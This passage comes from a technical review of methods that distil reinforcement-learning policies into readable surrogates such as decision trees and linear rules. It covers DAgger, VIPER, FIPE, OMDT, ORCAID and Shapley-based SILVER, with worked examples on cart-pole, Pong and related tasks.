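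The proof assumes that the mixture has a smooth density with its far tails cut off, and that each node has a single best question and a single most common action. As n grows, each estimated threshold approaches the exact one, so fewer states end up in the wrong leaf. Once few enough states are misplaced, the most common action in each leaf is also correct.

The theorem doesn't say how large n has to be. More importantly, the extracted tree converges to the greedy tree, not to the policy. Suppose a policy pushes right whenever twice the angle plus the angular velocity is positive, and that both features are independent with the same bell-shaped spread. A tree with one question can test only one feature. The better one to test is the angle, which matches the policy in about 85% of states, and more queries can't raise that figure. More questions would approximate the slanted boundary with a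 staircase, but a readable tree can't have many. Greedy search also picks each question without considering the ones that follow, and more queries don't change that.

The theorem also applies to states drawn from the mixture, which may differ from the states the policy visits. If all five recorded runs start with the pole almost upright, the mixture gives almost no weight to states in which the pole is tilted 10 degrees and falling. The tree could then be wrong about every such state without contradicting the theorem.

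### Would another sample give another tree?

The new states are random, so running the algorithm twice can produce two different trees. By the theorem, their actions should differ less as n grows. To test whether the trees' questions also became more alike, Bastani and colleagues used a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features. They extracted ten trees with their method and ten with the born-again algorithm. For each pair of trees from the same method, they measured the share of matching positions where both trees had the same feature and threshold.

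With n = 2,000, the average share of matching positions was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for born-again trees. With n = 20,000, it was 0.67 and 0.25, so even then about a third of the positions differed between two trees that their method built to describe the same model. Cart-pole has only four features, so each question has fewer close alternatives, which may make its trees more stable. The other stability studies discussed here also use tabular data such as medical records, not control policies.

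*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) explains when it matters that a tree's structure is partly due to chance. A tree that replaces the original model correctly describes how decisions are now made, even if chance affected its structure. But if the tree is meant to reveal something about the original model, a fresh sample should produce the same tree.

The algorithm tests each question before accepting it. It estimates the chance that a fresh sample of the same size would rank a rival question higher, and draws more states until that chance is small. Suppose that with 1,000 labelled states, the best question beats its closest rival by 0.01 in impurity, and that this lead has a standard error of 0.008. A fresh sample would be just as noisy, so the difference between the two samples' estimates of the lead has a standard error of √2 × 0.008, or about 0.0113. The lead is 0.884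 of these standard errors, so the rival has about a 19% chance of ranking higher in the fresh sample. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors, which takes 1,000 × (1.645/0.884)², or about 3,500 states. When there are several rivals, the algorithm adds up their chances of ranking higher.

Choosing between closely matched candidates requires many states. If the lead were 0.001, the same calculation would call for about 350,000. The researchers therefore cap the sample size and accept the current leader when the algorithm reaches the cap.

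In a simulation with five features, a five-layer tree was extracted from the same random forest 100 times. All 100 trees had the same structure only when up to a million states could be sampled at each node. With lower caps, the structure varied, but the trees still agreed with the forest about 95% of the time, and raising the cap barely improved this, so many different trees can have nearly the same fidelity. On records from 836 people screened for depression, with up to 500,000 new samples per node, the most common structure appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions.

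Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, test whole trees instead of single questions. They generate 100 candidate trees and group those that use the same features in the same positions. They then enlarge the sample until the same group would very probably come out best again. For trees of depth 3 and a fixed sample of 1,000 states, the most common structure appeared in 44% of repetitions on mammography data and 11% on breast-cancer data. With their procedure, the figures were 100% and 94%. The question-by-question test reached only 14% on the breast-cancer data. At depth 7, their procedure brought no visible improvement on that data, because too many candidate trees were almost equally good.

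Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, measure the instability of each question as well as reducing it. At each node, they repeatedly draw a new sample and fit a tree with a single question, typically 100 times. They then report two levels of stability:

- how often each feature wins
- how widely the threshold varies when a given feature wins

At each split, the tree uses the feature chosen most often across repetitions and that feature's most common threshold. This matters at every split because errors build up down the tree. A small shift in the first threshold changes which states reach the next split, and may change which feature is chosen there. In a simulated example with nine splits, the same feature was chosen in every repetition at eight of them, and in 97% of repetitions at the ninth.

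Lu and Lee also derive an approximate 95% interval for the threshold, under simplifying assumptions that include evenly spread samples and a single best threshold. It extends 3w/(2n) to either side of the estimate, where w is the width of the range searched and n is the number of samples. For a pole angle between −12 and 12 degrees and 1,000 samples, that is about 0.04 degrees. Some questions have several equally good thresholds, so more samples won't make the estimate settle on one. Repeated fits reveal this because their thresholds jump between the same few values or scatter across an interval.

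These frequencies probably explain the policy better than a single stabilised tree. In the 2017 cart-pole study, the cart's position and velocity were so highly correlated that the policy could use either to choose its action. With a large enough sample, the tree might always put position first because it is slightly better, and a reader would wrongly conclude that velocity mattered less. Reporting that position came first in 55 repetitions and velocity in 45 would be more accurate.

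These tests all draw fresh states from the same estimated distribution, so they don't show what would happen with different recorded runs. With five runs, that distribution may be badly off. A mixture of five clouds in four dimensions has 44 parameters, fitted to 1,000 recorded states that are far from independent. An investigator could get the same tree 100 times out of 100 and still get a different one from another five runs. As with CART, leaving out one run at a time is a partial check, though here the mixture has to be refitted as well.

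### States that could never occur

Because the new states are invented, some may be impossible. The pendulum simulator describes its state by the cosine of the angle, the sine of the angle and the angular velocity. For any angle, the squares of the cosine and sine add up to 1. A mixture model whose components treat features as independent draws the cosine and sine separately, so it can return 0.9 for both, although no angle has those values.

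Cart-pole is a milder case, since a real cart and pole could in principle take almost any combination of the four numbers, but many of those combinations never arise when the policy is in control. TREPAN has this problem more than the 2017 algorithm does, because it draws each feature from its own distribution and ignores correlations between features. The 2017 algorithm's mixture can at least place several clusters of samples along the line or curve that the real states follow.

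Invented states can distort an explanation if they are unlike anything the network trained on, because the actions it returns for them may be arbitrary. The tree can then use up some of its few questions describing arbitrary behaviour, and a seven-node tree has only three. Invented states also make a poor test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the usual error rate is not an appropriate measure when queries can include points that never occur in the real distribution.

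The pendulum result suggests that the damage is sometimes small. Almost none of the sampled states can have satisfied the rule about squares exactly, yet queries cut the error on held-out states by two thirds. If the sampled states lie close to real ones and the policy's output changes smoothly, its output at an impossible state can still indicate its output at possible states nearby.

One way to keep new states close to real ones is to start from recorded states. Zhou and colleagues (2018) create each new example by adding a little random noise to a recorded one. Further down the tree, they use only the recorded examples that reach the current node. Features that are correlated in the records then stay roughly correlated in the new data. Zhou and colleagues also take candidate thresholds only from the recorded data. Too little noise adds nothing new, and too much brings back the impossible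 combinations. If only three recorded states reach a node, all the new states there will be slight variations on those three.

Another option is a better model of the states. Bastani and colleagues leave more expressive distributions to future work, and Zhou and colleagues (2022) mention neural networks that learn to generate realistic examples. Such networks usually need a lot of data, so five runs are unlikely to be enough. Using knowledge of the system, where it exists, requires less data. For the pendulum, an investigator could sample an angle and compute its sine and cosine, so every sampled state is possible.

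The 2022 study also shows why a stable explanation can still face this objection. The structure of depth-3 trees was more stable when the researchers drew each feature independently than when they added noise to real records. Independent draws cover more of the space, which makes it easier to tell candidate trees apart. But the researchers warn that the trees may differ on combinations of features that are unlikely in practice.

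Whatever the sampling method, the investigator can show how much real data supports each part of the tree. Lu and Lee print the percentage of recorded examples at every node. According to one branch of a tree extracted from a model of Boston house prices, a large house in a poorer area could cost less than a smaller house in a richer one. Only 1.2% of the recorded houses were in that branch, so Lu and Lee gave it little practical weight. In a tree for a different model of the same data, two branches contained no recorded houses, and they left both out of their interpretation. For a control policy, it would make sense to show the number of runs as well as states, since 40 states in a leaf may all come from a few seconds of one run.

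An auditor may prefer to label a branch that no recorded state reaches rather than remove it. The queries behind the branch are evidence of which way the policy would push if the pole were 10 degrees over and falling. Because they don't test whether the pole ever reaches that state, finding out requires new runs in the environment.

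## What is gained by running the surrogate in the environment?

When an investigator checks a surrogate against recorded states, those states all result from the target policy's actions. With simulator access, the investigator can let the surrogate act instead, so that its own actions determine which states come next. A surrogate can do well on recorded states but badly when it controls the simulator, as the CART tree did in the 2017 cart-pole experiment.

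### How errors compound

Suppose a tree copies a cart-pole policy well while the pole is almost upright. Eventually the tree pushes the cart the wrong way, and the pole leans 4 degrees. The pole never leaned that far in the recorded runs, so the tree applies the rule in its outermost leaf. If that push is also wrong, the pole leans 7 degrees, even further from the recorded states. Researchers call this *compounding error*. It comes from a shift in the *state distribution*, which is how often each state occurs when a given policy is in control.

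The number of points a surrogate loses through its mistakes can grow faster than the length of the run. In a strict version of cart-pole where one wrong push ends the run, a surrogate that pushes wrongly once in 1,000 steps would lose about 19 points on average in a 200-step run and about 70 in a 400-step run. The loss is nearly four times as large because the longer run has twice as many chances to fail and each failure loses about twice as many remaining points. If the surrogate could instead recover from each mistake and lose only one point, it would lose an average of 0.2 points in 200 steps and 0.4 in 400.

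More generally, let ε be the surrogate's error rate on the states that the target policy visits, and T the number of steps in a run. If each step is worth at most one point, a first mistake with k steps left loses at most k points. Adding this up over the run gives a worst-case loss of about εT²/2. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a quadratic bound like this for plain imitation, which means fitting a model only to recorded behaviour.

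A log of competent runs contains few examples of what to do after a mistake, so it gives little evidence of whether the surrogate can recover from one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, similarly says that low error on demonstrations doesn't guarantee success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up when the learner is in control.

### DAgger: labelling the surrogate's own states

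The standard remedy is to let the surrogate make its mistakes and then look up what the target policy would have done. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". For a cart-pole tree, it works as follows:

1. Run the target policy, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
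2. Put the tree in control of the cart and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the target policy on each of those states.
4. Add the newly labelled states to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree to the whole pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the best tree.

If the first tree lets the pole lean 4 degrees, the second tree's data include the policy's correction at 4 degrees. The original algorithm also allows shared control in step 2. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy that gathers the data in round t as

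π_t = β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t,

where π* is the target policy, π̂_t is the current surrogate and β_t is the target policy's share of control. A high β_t in the early rounds keeps a poor first tree from filling the pool with hopeless states.

One part of DAgger's guarantee concerns the error rate. In each round, the current tree is evaluated on the states it produces. A *no-regret* learner's average error over many rounds approaches that of the single best tree chosen in hindsight for all those states. So if some tree of the allowed size matches the policy well on the whole pool, at least one tree in the sequence must match it nearly as well on its own states. Refitting to pooled data is one no-regret method, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that any other would also work.

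The other part turns an error rate into lost points. In a run where the surrogate controls the first k steps and the target policy controls the rest, setting k = 0 earns the target policy's full return. Raising k by one gives the surrogate one more step, which reduces the return by whatever its action loses if the target policy takes over immediately afterwards. When k reaches T, the surrogate controls the whole run, so its total shortfall is the sum of these one-step losses over the states it visits. If it errs at rate ε on those states, and no single wrong action loses more than u points, the shortfall is at most uTε, plus a small remainder.

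This bound grows in proportion to T, not T², as long as u is small. On cart-pole, a wrong push while the pole is upright loses almost no points because the policy can correct it on the next step, but when the pole is about to fall, one wrong push can lose all the remaining points. Then u is about as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger needs both simulator access and query access. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls continual access to the expert infeasible in many settings, although querying a stored network takes little compute. The textbook's alternative is *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which uses trial and error in the environment to make a learner's behaviour resemble a fixed set of demonstrations. It would suit the investigator mentioned earlier who has a simulator and five recordings but lost the network.

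### When recorded runs are enough

The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate. The penalty for long runs can disappear if we instead count how many runs the surrogate must match.

Suppose a target policy always takes the same action in a given state, and a tree matches it at every step of n independent runs. We can treat each run as one example, on which the tree either agrees throughout or doesn't. The learning-theory bound for a tree that fits its sample perfectly then applies to runs instead of states. For the depth-2 trees counted earlier, it implies with 95% confidence that the tree disagrees with the policy somewhere in at most a fraction 21.7/n of the policy's runs. In all other runs, the tree would have produced the same trajectory if it had been in control. Its expected loss is therefore at most 21.7/n of the maximum return, however long the runs are. This limit is about 2% for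 1,000 runs and 22% for 100, but for five runs it exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the general form of this result. For a deterministic policy, the number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate surrogates divided by the acceptable loss, so halving the acceptable loss doubles the number of runs. For a policy that randomises its actions, halving the acceptable loss takes about four times as many runs.

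All this assumes that some candidate can match the policy at every step. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) explain that the apparent gap between plain imitation and methods like DAgger closes when the learner can accurately represent the expert. They add that compounding errors are a particular problem when it can't, which is typical when a small model copies a large one. A tree kept small enough to read usually can't represent the policy accurately.

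Their own method, OVI, queries the expert during the learner's runs, as DAgger does, but learns to estimate how much future reward each action brings instead of copying the expert's choices. They tested it with learner networks smaller than the expert's, using either ten expert runs or ten rounds of queries. OVI earned more reward than plain imitation and DAgger, with the largest lead when the learner was much smaller than the expert. They also proved that, without stronger assumptions, no method can get this benefit from recorded runs alone. But OVI may not visit the same states as the expert even though it achieves the same return, so earning more reward doesn't make it a better account of what the expert does.

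### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani and colleagues found in their 2018 study that this produces much larger trees than the task requires, and they wanted small ones whose safety a computer could prove. Their algorithm, VIPER, adds a weight to each state:

1. Start with an empty table and put the target policy in control.
2. Run the policy in control for M trajectories. In the first round this is the target policy, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
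3. Label every visited state with the target policy's action.
4. Add the labelled states to the table.
5. Draw a new table from the pooled one, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
6. Fit a tree to the new table with CART, put that tree in control, and return to step 2.
7. After N rounds, test all N trees and keep the best.

The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

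where the minimum runs over the actions a. V(s) is the future reward the target policy expects from s, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The weight is thus the number of points lost through the worst possible action.

Suppose the target policy's expected remaining score is 120 in each of two cart-pole states. With the pole upright, the worse push would lower that score to 119. With the pole close to falling, it would lower it to 3. The weights are the differences, 1 and 117, so each draw is 117 times as likely to add the second state to the new table as the first. CART then chooses its splits to fit high-stakes states like the second. In low-stakes states, the tree's action can often differ from the policy's with little effect on the fit.

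Step 5 needs the Q-values as well as the policy's actions. Some networks already compute Q-values. For a network that outputs action probabilities instead, VIPER substitutes the logarithms of those probabilities. On cart-pole, a state then gets more weight when the network strongly favors one push over the other, which doesn't always mean that the wrong push would lose more reward.

Bastani and colleagues prove that a version of DAgger with these weights has a shortfall of at most Tε plus a small remainder, where ε is the weighted error that remains after fitting. The bound no longer includes the factor u. High-stakes states increase it only when the tree gets them wrong, whereas DAgger's bound weights every error as if it occurred where the stakes are highest.

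The theorem offers little assurance about actual trees, though. Ignoring constants, the number of rounds it requires is the square of the run length times the square of the largest weight. For cart-pole, with 200 steps and weights of up to 200 points, that is 1.6 billion rounds. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, roughly one whose only low point is the best solution, and fitting a decision tree doesn't meet that condition. The evidence for VIPER therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

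### Fewer disagreements, far less reward

Bastani and colleagues show why stakes matter with a task in which the policy that copies the target more closely performs worse. One version has a corridor of 21 cells, with the start in the middle and a limit of 33 steps. An exit nine cells to the left of the start leads down to a prize of 33 points. The right-hand end, ten cells from the start, holds a prize of 32.5 points. The left-hand end, one cell past the exit, is a dead end worth nothing. The target policy walks nine steps left and takes the exit.

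Suppose the only surrogates allowed are "always go left" and "always go right". The first disagrees with the target policy on one of the 11 steps in its run, but that step takes it past the exit, and it earns nothing. The second disagrees on 10 of its 11 steps and earns 32.5 points. The contrast is greater in longer corridors.

This argument is convincing for controllers but supports the opposite conclusion for explanations. "The policy goes left" is correct until the final turn, whereas "the policy goes right" is false almost everywhere. "The policy goes left" is therefore the better explanation, even though it would make a useless controller and omits the decision on which the whole reward depends.

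The example also doesn't quite support VIPER's weights. It shows the benefit of penalising a surrogate according to the action it actually takes, whereas VIPER's weights depend on the worst action available. In this task, trying to go down where there is no exit ends the run with no points, so the worst action loses all 33 points in every cell between the two ends. These cells therefore have equal weights, and a count of weighted errors would still favour "always go left".

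### Smaller trees, many more runs

VIPER's clearest success is on the video game Pong, which Bastani and colleagues reduced to seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. The score is points won minus points lost over 21 rounds, and the target network scored a perfect 21. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
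|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A 769-node tree that plays perfectly is about a tenth the size of DAgger's, which makes automatic checks much faster. But it contains 384 questions, too many for anyone to take in at a glance. The 31-node tree has 15 questions and could fit on a page, but it only draws with an opponent that the network beats 21–0.

Among the other tasks, a tree with a single question was enough for cart-pole, while the tree for the simulated running robot was far too large to read. These results measure return and tree size, not how often the trees and the networks chose the same action.

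A surrogate can get a perfect score in the environment and still behave differently from the original network. On a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree kept the ball in play for all 250 steps in each of 50 test games. An automatic search then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so someone using the tree to look for the network's weaknesses would have reported one that didn't exist.

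VIPER's trees have fewer nodes than DAgger's, but building them still takes many runs. For Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds of 10 trajectories, or 800 games, and the target policy labelled every state in them. On cart-pole with 200 steps per run, the same schedule would yield 160,000 labelled states, compared with 1,000 in five recordings. Testing the 80 trees takes further runs. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* reports that DAgger can perform satisfactorily with a much smaller dataset than plain imitation needs, but that is little help to someone who has five logs and cannot collect more.

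An investigator who has the simulator and the network should also consider running the target policy 800 times. Those runs show what the policy normally does, which is usually what an explanation is meant to describe. In VIPER's Pong schedule, only the first 10 of the 800 games come from the target policy. This makes little difference if the later trees play almost as the network does. Otherwise, much of the table consists of situations the network would never have reached, and some of the tree's splits describe those situations. ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, stays closer to the policy's own runs by altering states that the policy visited. Runs by the surrogate are most useful for an explanation when the reader wants to know how the policy would recover from trouble.

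### Putting agreement back into the objective

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that VIPER and similar methods pursue reward when their stated purpose is to explain. Their method, FIPE, scores a surrogate on

return − η × (π(a|s) − π̃(a|s))²,

where π(a|s) and π̃(a|s) are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to action a in state s. The number η sets how much disagreement costs. If a network attacks with probability 0.9, a tree that attacks in that state pays 0.01η and a tree that retreats pays 0.81η.

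CART can't optimise this score directly, so FIPE uses the score to choose between trees. In each round, FIPE collects new states while the network and the tree share control, fits one tree with the new data and one without, and keeps the tree with the higher score. It stores the best trees so far in a ranked library of at most ten, and runs a short test after each round to decide which ones stay.

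Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on two battle tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II, one with three soldiers on each side and the other with eight.

| Method | Agreement, 3 soldiers | Wins, 3 soldiers | Agreement, 8 soldiers | Wins, 8 soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |

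In the smaller battle, FIPE's tree agreed with the network most often and also performed best. VIPER's agreement was the lowest of the three, as would be expected if its weights give little weight to low-stakes states. In the larger battle, FIPE raised agreement by less than three percentage points. VIPER and DAgger agreed with the network almost equally often there, but one won about 1 battle in 140 and the other more than 1 in 5, so agreement is not enough to predict the win rate in that task.

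FIPE needs plenty of data as well, since each method could collect up to 30,000 labelled states. Its score still includes the return. Someone who wants only to explain the policy could drop the return term, run DAgger without weights, and choose the final tree by its agreement with the target policy on fresh runs of that policy.

### Using the stakes without new runs

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* applies VIPER's idea to situations where the surrogate never takes control. Its method, EXPLAIN, fits a linear rule to a fixed set of the expert's trajectories. The *advantage* of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse action a is in state s than what the expert would normally do. EXPLAIN adjusts the rule to raise its average advantage on the recorded states, minus a penalty for differences between the rule's action probabilities and the expert's.

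The researchers tested EXPLAIN with 3, 5 and 10 trajectories, about as many as this kind of investigator might have. One task was pole balancing with 100 numbered actions, designed so that several produced almost the same force. Plain imitation treats substituting one such action for another as an error, but their advantages are nearly equal, so EXPLAIN can ignore the difference. EXPLAIN reached a higher average return than plain imitation, with less variation between repeats. On a mountain-car task with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm, plain imitation was good enough.

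In a third test, the expert was a trading program, and a standard measure of feature importance suggested that most of its many inputs mattered. The fitted rule was much simpler. It buys when the volume of offers to buy exceeds the volume of offers to sell at the best prices, and sells short in the opposite case. This rule made money in a simulation without transaction costs, so it captures something profitable, but the expert may well use its other inputs in ways the rule leaves out.

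EXPLAIN needs the expert's Q-values and action probabilities for every recorded state, which an ordinary log doesn't contain. It also learns only from states the expert visited, so its errors can still compound. The theory behind it includes a guarantee on return, but a very loose one. If future points are discounted by 1% per step, the guarantee subtracts 495,000 times the square of the largest difference between the two policies in any state. For a difference of 0.1, it subtracts 4,950 points, although a policy that earns at most one point per step can't earn more than 100 in total after discounting.

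### Why not optimise the tree directly?

Copying a network may be the wrong approach if the goal is a high return. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for the tree of a given size that has the highest return. Their method, OMDT, treats this as an optimisation problem whose unknowns include the tree's tests and how often each action occurs in each state. Constraints ensure that these frequencies are possible in the environment and that the action in every state matches the tree's output. A standard solver then looks for the highest return, and can sometimes prove that no better tree of that size exists.

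With trees of at most seven questions and two hours of computing, OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 small tasks. It did much better on a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice with holes, where its tree scored 0.68 and VIPER's 0.19 on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best possible policy. VIPER's tree had used some of its few leaves on the right side of the grid, which the optimal policy often crosses but the tree never reached. That left too few leaves to avoid the holes on its own route. On tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, OMDT ran out of time and VIPER won by 0.80 to 0.43.

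*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) speeds up this kind of search by alternately evaluating a tree and improving it. Its results against OMDT were mixed, in tests on tasks with up to 7,958 states. The paper also describes an "imitation gap", meaning that the best readable policy for a task may behave differently from the best policy overall, so imitating the best overall policy can be counterproductive.

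This is a good reason not to use imitation when the aim is a readable controller. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) have that aim in *MAVIPER*, which extends VIPER to teams of agents. They judge their trees by performance because, they write, "our goal is to *deploy* these policies, not the expert ones". OMDT and SPOT also require a complete list of the environment's states and the probabilities of moving between them, which is available for few real systems.

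But a directly optimised tree is a new policy. It can't explain the target policy, which plays no part in the search. If two networks control the same process and only one of them behaves dangerously, the method returns the same tree for both. The leaves that VIPER's tree used for the right side of the ice didn't improve its score, but they help explain the optimal policy because they describe places where that policy goes.

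Vos and Verwer's results also illustrate how much a high-scoring tree can omit. In one task, a robot crosses a space of 125 cells, any of which may destroy it. OMDT found a seven-question tree that scored as well as the optimal policy. The tool dtcontrol, which builds a tree that copies a policy in every state, needed 68 questions. A smaller exact copy may exist, but a reader who wants to know what the optimal policy does in every cell probably needs a tree closer in size to the larger one.

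## Which other kinds of surrogate can be learned from little data?

CART trees often grow large because each split tests only one feature, so a slanted boundary has to be approximated by a staircase of splits. Fitting each step requires recorded states near it, so a surrogate that can represent slanted boundaries directly needs far fewer states for the same policy. In general, the better a surrogate's form suits the policy, the less data it needs, but the investigator has to choose the form before knowing what the policy looks like.

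### Slanted splits with a formula in each region

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues designed ORCAID for policies whose actions are amounts, such as a force. It works as follows:

1. Run the target policy, record the states it visits, and rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1.
2. Group the states into clusters of similar states and keep only the centre of each cluster.
3. Pick centres at random, add a little noise to each, and query the policy on the resulting states.
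4. Split these states with a slanted question and fit a linear formula for the action on each side. Choose the split that leaves the smallest squared error, then repeat inside each group.
5. Merge neighbouring regions where a single formula fits well enough.
6. Run the surrogate in the environment, add states where its action is far from the policy's, and refit, as in DAgger.

ORCAID uses clustering to handle unevenly distributed data. If 900 of 1,000 recorded states have the pole almost upright, those 900 mostly determine an ordinary fit. ORCAID picks every cluster centre equally often, so a rarely visited region can have as much influence as a crowded one. The drawback is that the fit no longer gives the most weight to the policy's most common states.

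To find a slanted split, the algorithm picks a few data points at random and tries the line or plane that passes through them. It repeats this many times and, if the best candidate still fits poorly, adjusts it with an evolutionary search. It also drops any feature from a region's formula if doing so barely raises the error.

For a mountain-car policy with a continuous force, the result was two rules:

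- **If any of three conditions holds:** force = 0.8 × position + 0.4.
- **Otherwise:** force = 0.6 × position − 0.5 × velocity − 0.9.

Both features lie between 0 and 1, so the first formula is always at least 0.4 and the second is always at most −0.3. The first rule therefore always pushes the car right, the second always pushes it left, and the three conditions determine when it switches. These two rules earned the same return as the network. Their size is 16, which counts five coefficients in the conditions, five numbers in the formulas and six uses of a condition. Over nine runs (three fits to each of three trained policies), the average size was 24 and the average return was 98% of the network's.

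### Smaller models, but not always closer ones

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with CART, Cubist and RuleFit on nine tasks, giving each method the same kind of sampled data and the same DAgger loop. Like ORCAID, Cubist puts a linear formula in each region, but it tests one feature at a time. RuleFit adds up yes-or-no rules and the original features in a single formula. The table shows five of the tasks. Errors are mean squared differences from the policy's action, in thousandths, and are comparable only within a row.

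| Task | ORCAID error | Cubist error | CART error | ORCAID size | Cubist size | CART size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 17 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 49 | 185 |
| Pendulum | 24 | 21 | 37 | 59 | 250 | 1,625 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 12 | 12 | 42 | 146 | 1,595 | 4,147 |
| Swimming robot | 59 | 36 | 58 | 62 | 2,761 | 2,384 |
| Running robot | 51 | 42 | 72 | 3,215 | 7,500 | 6,032 |

ORCAID produced smaller models than CART and Cubist on all nine tasks. Its models matched the policy more closely than CART's on seven tasks, but Cubist, the closest competing method, had a lower error than ORCAID on seven. RuleFit's models were smaller than ORCAID's on six tasks but less accurate on eight.

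The sizes exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The researchers let each method grow until its results stopped improving, and Cubist kept improving for a long time. On the swimming robot, a Cubist model with only ten rules had a size of about 200 and an error of 49, still lower than ORCAID's. The size measure also makes trees look large because it counts every feature at each leaf. A mountain-car tree with seven splits and eight leaves has a size of 40.

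A small size doesn't guarantee easy reading either. One ORCAID model of the swimming robot has just two regions, but the condition that separates them combines five inputs, and one of the formulas adds up seven. (To judge readability, the researchers asked language models instead of people.)

Even this crude model led to evidence that the network had not fully learned the robot's symmetry. The model's first region covers states in which the robot's body is folded, apparently for a power stroke. Because the robot is symmetric, the same rule should also work with a joint bent the other way. The researchers mirrored rules like this one and let them override the network in the mirrored states, which sometimes raised the return by a few percent.

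ORCAID's standard settings use between 1,000 and 100,000 recorded steps, but it was also tested with about five runs' worth of data. Cutting the pendulum recording from 20,000 steps to 1,000, or five standard runs of 200 steps, lowered the surrogate's return from 92% of the network's to 84%. Cutting the swimming recording from 100,000 steps to 5,000, or five standard runs of 1,000 steps, lowered it from 90% to 82%.

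Reducing the number of queried states lowered the results more. With 1,000 states instead of 5,000, the pendulum figure fell to 76%, and with 5,000 instead of 20,000, the swimming figure fell to 72%. This matters less to an investigator who has the stored network, because querying more states takes little compute. However, the surrogate could still collect new runs of its own in all these tests, and the figures measure returns, not agreement. Someone with only a log could still fit slanted splits and linear formulas, but would have to skip steps 3 and 6.

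### Shapley values and the states near a boundary

Recorded states far from a boundary between actions do little to show where that boundary lies. SILVER, another method for small surrogates, fits its rule only to states near a boundary. It finds these states with Shapley values, which ReShap instead reports alongside its surrogates.

A Shapley value is one feature's share of the credit for an output. In this example, a left push is −1 and a right push is +1. The function v(C) is the policy's average action over the states it visits that match the current state on the features in C. Suppose the policy pushes right in the current state, and its average action over all states is 0. The average is 0.2 among states with the same angle and 0.6 among states with the same angular velocity. With both features known, the action is 1.

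Learning the angle first raises the average by 0.2, and learning it second raises it by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The angle's Shapley value is the mean of the two, 0.3. The same calculation for angular velocity gives the mean of 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.7. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the action and the overall average. With n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

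where the sum runs over every set C of the other features. The weights average over all the orders in which the features could become known.

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, use these values to build a rule for the whole policy:

1. Compute the Shapley values of every recorded state and treat them as a point with one coordinate per feature.
2. Group the points into as many clusters as there are actions.
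3. For each pair of clusters, find points about equally far from both centres.
4. Look up the recorded states that these points came from.
5. Fit a linear boundary through those states.

They applied this to three cart-pole networks, using 100 runs of each. For one network, the rule is to push right when

0.193 × position + 0.523 × velocity + angle + angular velocity

is at least 0.0014, and left otherwise. The rule for another network gives position a weight of 0.5, so the two networks may differ in how strongly they react to the cart's drift. All three rules earned the maximum return of 500 in ten test runs, though that doesn't show how often they agreed with the networks.

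On mountain car, two of the three rules received more reward than the networks they came from, so they must have acted differently in some states. Those two rules also show why a readable formula needs its units stated. In the simulator's usual units, the published versions would always push right, which can't get the underpowered car up the hill, so the inputs were presumably rescaled.

### When clusters and actions don't match

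SILVER assumes that each cluster corresponds to one action, but this need not hold. For example, two nearly identical cart-pole states, both with the pole leaning right and swinging left, can lie on opposite sides of the policy's boundary, so that it pushes right (1) in the first and left (−1) in the second. Suppose the average action is 0.9 across states with that angle, −0.9 across states with that angular velocity, and 0 overall. The Shapley values for angle and angular velocity are then (1.4, −0.4) in the first state and (0.4, −1.4) in the second. In the mirror-image states, where the pole leans left and swings right, they are (−0.4, 1.4) for a right push and (−1.4, 0.4) for a left push. Each pair of values is closer to a pair for the opposite action than to the other pair for the same action, so clustering can group states with different actions.

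Grouping these four points into two clusters puts the two right-leaning states in one and the two left-leaning states in the other, because those pairs are closest. Each cluster then contains one left push and one right push. A rule fitted to the boundary between the clusters would separate states by direction of lean, and so would misdescribe the policy.

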